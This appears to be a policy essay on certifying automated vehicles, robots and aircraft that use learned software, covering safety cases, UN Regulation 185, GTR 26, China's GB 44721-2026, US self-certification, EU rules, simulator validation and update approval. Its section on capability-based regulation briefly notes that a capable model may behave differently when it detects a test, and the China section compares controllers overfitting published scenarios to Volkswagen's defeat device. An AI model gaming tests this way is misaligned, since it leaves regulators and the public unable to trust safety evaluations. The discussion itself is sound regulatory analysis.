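Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car stops for pedestrians in rain at up to 50 km/h. It submits 20,000 simulated encounters, 60 track tests and the logs of a year's supervised driving. The certifier first checks whether the evidence supports the claim. If the simulated rain was always light, the manufacturer has to run more tests or limit its claim to light rain. She then checks that the tests used the software that will go on sale, asks how the manufacturer knows that the simulated brakes match the real ones, and looks for hazards that the manufacturer has not addressed. Because she will never see most of the company's decisions, she also audits how it makes them, including who can stop a release and what happens when a test driver reports something odd.

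The certifier may also repeat some of the manufacturer's tests. If 5 per cent of the reported passes are wrong, 20 randomly chosen repeats have a 64 per cent chance of exposing at least one error, and 60 have a 95 per cent chance. But 60 repeats without an error can't rule out a fault that appears in one encounter in a thousand. The certifier's own tests mainly help her judge whether to believe the manufacturer's much larger body of evidence.

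In the car industry, prior approval is called type approval, and nobody may sell a vehicle until the authority approves it. The great advantage of this system is that the authority can find faults before the vehicle reaches the public, but it is slow and depends on officials who understand the technology.

Under self-certification, the manufacturer declares that its product meets the rules, and the authority checks afterwards. This works well when a rule contains a test that anyone can repeat. For example, a regulator can buy a car, measure its stopping distance and demand a recall if the distance is too long. No such test exists for whether an automated system drives as well as a careful human, so a declaration that it does is much harder to check.

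Either system can use a safety case. The authority then receives the reasoning along with the results, and a manufacturer with an unusual design can explain why it is safe. The weakness is that the manufacturer chooses the argument. Consumer Reports (2026) warned in comments to NHTSA that without independent evaluation a safety case could become a "documentation exercise".

### When a simulator comes under scrutiny

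Publishing a chess program or running a driving simulator in a university does not normally require safety approval. Legal duties begin when a manufacturer uses a simulator's output to support a claim about a machine. The CARLA simulator could therefore be subject to audit when a car maker uses it in a safety case, even though a student could run the same code without any legal duty.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs EU type approval of automated driving, includes a part on the credibility of "virtual toolchains". A toolchain is the simulator and its models, data and supporting software. The manufacturer must address five properties: what the toolchain can do, how accurately it reproduces physical data, whether its code and data are sound, whether its users are competent, and whether it suits the purpose. The assessment concerns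 a stated use, as in the FDA's guidance for medical devices.

A UN regulation on driver assistance, available on EUR-Lex, contains a similar annex. Regulators can therefore scrutinize simulators even when a human driver must supervise the finished system.

### Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26

In June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, voted on two closely matched sets of rules for self-driving vehicles, one for each of two treaties. Countries that apply a regulation under the 1958 Agreement recognize one another's type approvals, and UN Regulation No. 185 would give them a common basis for approving self-driving vehicles. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) falls under the 1998 Agreement, which also suits countries that rely on self-certification, such as the United States.

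The United States, China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and seven others voted on 24 June to add GTR 26 to the treaty's registry, according to GlobalAutoRegs' meeting record, *ADS* (2026). Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. The vote did not change any country's domestic law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each signatory is expected to start incorporating some or all of the text into its own rules, and must give written reasons if it decides it cannot.

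Regulation 185 should take effect about 30 January 2027. Under the treaty notification dated 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026), it will be adopted and enter into force after six months unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object in that time. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) also gave January 2027, but UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) expected the regulation to take effect about a month after the vote. In early December 2026 it is still legally a draft, and no authority can yet approve a vehicle under it. Countries that object, or give notice that they will not apply it yet, will not be bound when it takes effect.

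Both texts require the system to pose no unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. This is the parity standard in Britain's 2024 Act, and it is just as hard to measure here. Consumer Reports told NHTSA that comparison with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective criteria. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft uses a safety case instead of a single performance threshold. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, likewise said that the rules rely more on the management system, safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026)).

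A company's safety management system is its set of processes for finding hazards, deciding on releases and responding to incidents. It has to cover the vehicle's whole life, and auditors inspect it. Such an audit could find failings that a track test could not, such as Uber's weak supervision of its operators before the Tempe crash.

The manufacturer must also present evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the main provisions on coverage. The manufacturer must describe how it identifies and generates scenarios for normal driving, critical situations and system failures. It must also state the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage", where ODD means the operating domain. Assessors judge the three kinds of testing together, so a track test on ice could fill a gap left by a simulator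 that doesn't model ice.

Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, quotes passages that make real-world testing one of the three sources of evidence. These passages do not support its conclusion that miles driven no longer count as evidence, but they do mean that a large mileage figure is not enough without an account of the conditions it covered. Sifakis made a similar demand of companies that cite billions of simulated miles.

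But the quoted passages do not supply the coverage criterion that Sifakis says is missing. The manufacturer proposes the metric and the target, and the authority decides whether the result is "reasonable". Authorities could disagree, and a manufacturer could apply to the more lenient one, because other countries would then recognize the approval. When Switzerland asked about a provision on the competence of authorities, Britain's representative replied that it applied only to the authority granting the approval. The system therefore depends heavily on the least demanding authority that grants approvals.

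### The authority's own tests

Under Regulation 185, the authority can run confirmatory tests. The detailed procedure is still being worked out in a guidance document. The European Commission proposed that assessors may run these tests virtually, within the capability of their toolchain (GlobalAutoRegs). The standards body SAE International wanted to specify that the tests verify the accuracy of the manufacturer's own testing (GlobalAutoRegs). SAE separately proposed letting assessors identify situations the manufacturer had left out and request evidence on them, under protocols agreed with the manufacturer (GlobalAutoRegs).

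If the authority repeats a simulated test on the manufacturer's own toolchain, it can discover that the manufacturer misreported the result. But if the simulated tyres have too much grip, the second run will contain the same error, and only a physical test or a simulator with independent models can expose it.

Another proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), covers what happens when the authority's test shows an apparent failure. The manufacturer would repeat the test. If it got the same result, it would develop a remedy. If not, it and the authority would discuss the difference and agree on what to do next. This is fair to the manufacturer, since the assessor may have made a mistake. But some real failures are intermittent, as in the track tests of the Apollo software, so the guidance should require several repeats before anyone treats a pass as grounds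 for doubting the authority's result.

### Reporting after approval and unfinished parts

Manufacturers must keep monitoring their vehicles after approval and record safety-relevant data on board. The draft that Consumer Reports reviewed required prompt notice of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant events and periodic reports on wider trends. Consumer Reports wanted American reports to include the miles driven with the system engaged.

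Monitoring works best if it gives warning before anyone is hurt. The European Commission tested two possible warning signs, distance to the vehicle ahead and time to collision, on driving records that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes (GlobalAutoRegs). The distance measure scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Crashes are so rare that most alerts from such a measure would still be false, so it is better suited to tracking a fleet's trend than to judging a single drive. It also would not have caught the Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses on clear roads.

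Work on the rules continues. Governments foresee at least two rounds of amendments (GlobalAutoRegs), and working papers from October 2026 show what they may have to fix:

- Britain found requirements with no matching assessment, and assessments with no matching requirement.
- Britain also raised the question of how a vehicle should perform when remote support that it expects does not arrive.
- Japan asked how to treat "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to driving decisions. Investigators may struggle to reproduce such a system's behaviour or find the cause of a crash.

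The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) rightly calls the regulations the beginning of a framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

### China's mandatory standard

China helped lead the work on GTR 26 and has since issued its own, more detailed standard, GB 44721-2026, for cars, buses and lorries with Level 3 or Level 4 automation. It was published on 30 July 2026 and applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later (GlobalAutoRegs). A Level 3 system can ask a person in the vehicle to take over. If that person fails to do so, the system must bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition and must be capable of changing lanes to get there. A Level 4 system must handle everything within its operating domain.

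Beijing Daily's *全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026) reports the industry ministry's own comparison of the Chinese standard with GTR 26. The ministry says the Chinese standard covers all of GTR 26's core technical content, sets finer requirements for each level, and adds more on training and informing users. The standard also keeps the combination of several kinds of test but adds standardized scenarios.

Uniform scenarios let an authority compare manufacturers and prevent them from choosing only tests that suit them. But developers can train for a known test. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the standard emissions test and reduced emissions during it. A learned controller could overfit to a published set of scenarios without anyone intending to cheat. Authorities can reduce this problem by publishing the type of scenario but keeping the exact speeds, distances and timings secret until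 the day of the test.

### The American system

American manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover features such as brakes, lights and crash protection. None of these standards tests how well software drives. NHTSA instead relies on its power to investigate defects and seek recalls, as it did with Cruise and Waymo. States can also control who operates on their roads, and California's suspension of Cruise's permits took effect faster than any new federal standard could have.

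| | UN Regulation 185 | China's GB 44721-2026 | US federal system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Draft until about 30 January 2027 | Published; applies from July 2027 | In force |
| Who decides before sale | Approval authority | Government | Manufacturer |
| Evidence of driving ability | Safety case, three kinds of test, authority's own tests | Several kinds of test, including uniform scenarios | No federal test |

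Some American vehicle standards assume that every vehicle has a driver, for example by requiring mirrors or a foot-operated brake. NHTSA has studied how 81 of the standards apply to unconventional designs (NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment*). In June 2026 it published 14 final rules to remove obsolete text (Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear*, 2026).

A manufacturer whose vehicle still conflicts with a standard can ask for a temporary exemption. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, obtained one in 2026 for a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals. Exemptions have traditionally been limited to 2,500 vehicles a year for each manufacturer. NHTSA can attach conditions to them, which gives it some of the leverage of an approval authority. But a vehicle needs an exemption because of its hardware. The same software would have been no safer in a car with a steering wheel and ordinary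 controls, yet Zoox might not have needed an exemption for that car.

Waymo's low rate of injury crashes is the best argument for the American approach, because a long approval process could have delayed that benefit. The best argument against it is that Waymo's cars also passed school buses with children nearby, and the public discovered the fault at the same time as the engineers. Waymo's good record is also little evidence of how safe a less careful competitor would be, and that competitor could enter the federal market by certifying its own vehicles.

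NHTSA is moving slowly towards some of the methods in the UN rules. On 31 July 2026 it opened a year-long consultation on voluntary guidance that may include chapters on safety cases, safety management systems and advanced testing methods. It has also asked to renew its crash-reporting requirements for three years in what it calls a streamlined form (NHTSA). Voluntary guidance could help a conscientious company, but it would not give NHTSA the power to reject a poor safety case.

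### Machinery and the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties according to how people use an AI system. AI that performs a safety function in a regulated product counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess that product. The AI's provider must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs and allow for human oversight.

The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to cars and aircraft only indirectly, because the Commission has to take them into account when it writes vehicle or aviation rules. They originally applied directly to industrial machinery, so the maker of a robot arm with a learned safety function had to comply with both machinery law and the Act. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 ended their direct application to machinery and postponed them by a year, to August 2028, for AI in products that are still directly covered, such as lifts.

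The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies to robot makers from January 2027, requires an outside body to assess machinery whose safety functions depend on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". That phrase clearly covers a controller that keeps learning in the factory, but it is less clear whether it covers a network that the maker freezes before sale.

Manufacturers had a reasonable case for the change. Two laws can cover the same hazard with different paperwork, and a machinery inspector knows more about crushing injuries than a general AI regulator does. But a robot's learned controller can fail because of poor training data, which traditional machinery rules hardly address. If the sector's rules do not adopt the AI Act's requirements on data and logging, the change will have removed a safeguard. Neither law covers simulator credibility in as much detail as the vehicle rules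 do, even though robot makers rely on simulation at least as heavily as vehicle makers. Humanoid robots are a particularly difficult case because their dedicated safety standard is also unfinished.

### Machine learning in aircraft

Civil aviation has the strictest rules for approval before use and the least developed route for approving learned software. Developers of conventional flight software trace each requirement to the code that implements it, then show that their tests have exercised that code. A neural network's behaviour comes from millions of learned numbers, none of which an engineer can trace to a requirement. Tests can easily run every line of the program, but this reveals almost nothing because the same few lines do the arithmetic for every input.

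The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed an approach called learning assurance. Applicants for certification must justify the training data, control the training process and show that the neural network performs well on new data from its operating domain. EASA's 2024 concept paper covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. It leaves more autonomous systems for later and excludes systems that continue to learn in service. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications based on this work, with further rules to follow for particular areas of aviation.

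In 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap that distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which changes during use, and favours starting with low-risk applications. The roadmap does not set certification rules, and applicants still have to agree with the FAA on how to show compliance for each project, so neither agency has opened a routine path for a neural network to take sole control of an airliner. The X-62A could fly with learned controllers because it is a military research aircraft that is not subject to civil certification and carries safety pilots.

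This caution is easier to defend in aviation than on the road. Airliners are already extremely safe, so a learned controller could make them much less safe but only slightly safer. Human drivers kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, so delaying a safer car would allow many more deaths than delaying a safer airliner.

### Physical consequence or AI capability

Regulators can base duties on the physical harm a machine can do to people or on how capable its AI is. One argument for using physical harm is that capability is a poor guide to danger. A tiny network in an insulin pump is more dangerous than a very capable model that only plays chess, because the pump can kill its user. Regulators can also use the possible harms to decide what to test. Sector regulators already know about braking distances, doses and falling loads, and they can tie each duty to a hazard that the manufacturer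 can measure and reduce.

The case for regulating capability has become stronger as general models have begun to control equipment. GPT-6.2 Astra, a general language model, completed some tasks on two-armed robots. The same model could run a warehouse robot and a hospital trolley, so one fault could appear in several industries, and each industry's regulator would see only some of the incidents. A more capable model can also find unforeseen ways to complete a task, and may behave differently if it detects a test. The robot maker often cannot inspect the model, and only the model's developer can investigate such problems at their source.

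Whether a machine needs approval should depend on the physical harm it could cause, because the same model may be safe in one machine and dangerous in another. A rule based only on the model's capabilities would miss insulin pumps, which can injure people even when their controllers are simple. When a machine's maker buys the controller from someone else, approving the machine is not enough. The model's developer should also have to disclose known faults, give notice before changing the model and share incident reports across industries.

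A British paper on vehicle regulation considers approving a driving system separately from the vehicle, which would avoid repeating the audit for every model of car. It warns that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

### How far simulation may replace physical tests

Supporters of simulation can point out that physical test programmes leave out the most dangerous cases. Testers will not send a real child into the road in front of a car, and they may see only a few kinds of weather in a week at a track. In simulation, they can repeat an encounter with a thousand small variations, and fixes can reach the road sooner. The FDA accepted an insulin simulator in place of animal trials, which helped research on artificial pancreases.

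Opponents can use the same example, because the simulator underestimated hypoglycaemia and researchers learned this because human trials still followed. According to University of York guidance on testing automated vehicles, simulation suits hazards that engineers already know about but is less suited to showing that a system can withstand unknown ones, so some tests with real vehicles will always be necessary. The guidance also requires manufacturers to validate a simulation before using it to justify fewer road tests.

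Vehicle regulators are now considering virtual tests as an optional alternative in other UN rules. At a workshop in May 2026, most participants wanted to build on the text for automated driving (GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026)). Participants had not yet agreed on uncertainties, safety margins, levels of credibility and the skills auditors need. A later summary also lists the qualifications of authorities and testing services among the open issues (GlobalAutoRegs).

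Safety margins offer a practical way to settle part of this dispute. Suppose paired trials show that the simulated stopping distance is within 1.5 metres of the real one 95 per cent of the time. A regulator could accept virtual braking tests in the conditions those trials covered, but require the simulated car to stop 1.5 metres shorter than a real car would have to. A manufacturer with a more accurate simulator would be given a smaller margin, and one with no paired trials would have to do the physical tests. This approach is not yet possible for perception, because nobody has a comparable margin for failing to recognize a person.

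Simulation should replace physical tests one safety claim at a time. It can cover most of the test variations once physical trials have measured its errors, but each new vehicle still needs some physical trials, including some in situations that the engineers did not choose.

### Who should validate the simulator

There are good reasons to let manufacturers validate their own simulators. They know the vehicle, own the test data and update the simulator every week. An outside laboratory would take months to understand the simulator and might need trade secrets from several suppliers. If the authority validated the simulator itself, it could later be reluctant to admit that the simulator was wrong.

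The argument for outside assessment is that a manufacturer benefits from a favourable result and can influence it through many small choices, such as which trials to compare, which errors to report and when to stop looking for more. The Boeing 737 MAX illustrates the risk of relying on the manufacturer. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing, and investigators criticized the agency's oversight after two crashes killed 346 people. The aircraft used conventional software, which is easier to review than a neural network.

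Aviation also offers a better precedent in its approval of full-flight simulators for pilot training. Authorities evaluate each simulator against data from the real aircraft and recheck it regularly. In simulators approved at the highest level, experienced pilots can complete their training on a new aircraft type before they fly it. These checks work because the authority only has to compare the simulator with measurements, not build one itself. Training pilots demands less of a simulator than certifying a controller does, because pilots use their own judgement and fly under supervision at first.

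A similar division of labour would suit cars and robots. The manufacturer would build and document the simulator, then lock its version. The authority or an independent laboratory would choose perhaps 40 situations, and the manufacturer would submit its predictions before anyone ran the physical trials, so it could not tune the simulator to fit the results. Forty trials without a false pass would put the rate of false passes below about 7 per cent in similar situations. That result would be too weak to prove that a car is safe, but the trials would expose a seriously misleading simulator at modest cost.

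### When an update needs new approval

Waymo's school-bus fault is a strong reason to review every significant update, because a change to one part of the software disrupted another. Retraining a network can also improve its average performance while introducing an unexpected fault. If a car's software has changed since an authority approved it, the certificate describes a version the car no longer runs.

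Requiring a new approval for each update could delay safety fixes. In the same incident, Waymo installed its fix on every affected car within three weeks of deciding on it. If a new approval had taken three months, the cars would have kept a known fault all winter or stopped running. Frequent reviews could also encourage companies to save up their fixes and release them in large batches, which are harder to test. The Netherlands has proposed that authorities audit a company's processes for managing data, training and changes instead of re-approving each model update.

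Process audits are necessary but would not be enough, because a company can follow a good process and still release a bad update. UN vehicle rules generally require manufacturers to notify the authority of changes to an approved type, and the authority can then decide whether it needs more tests. For learned software, it would be better to agree in advance which changes need approval before release. These should include any change that widens the operating domain, alters the fallback, weakens a runtime guard or replaces the main network. For smaller changes, the manufacturer could rerun an agreed set of tests, including every past failure, and send the results to the authority. The FDA already lets medical device makers get advance approval for a plan of future changes.

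Manufacturers need a faster way to install urgent fixes. They could install a fix at once and submit the evidence afterwards, provided they limited operation until the review was complete. In Austin, this would have meant keeping the cars off the road during the morning and afternoon school runs, as the school district had asked.
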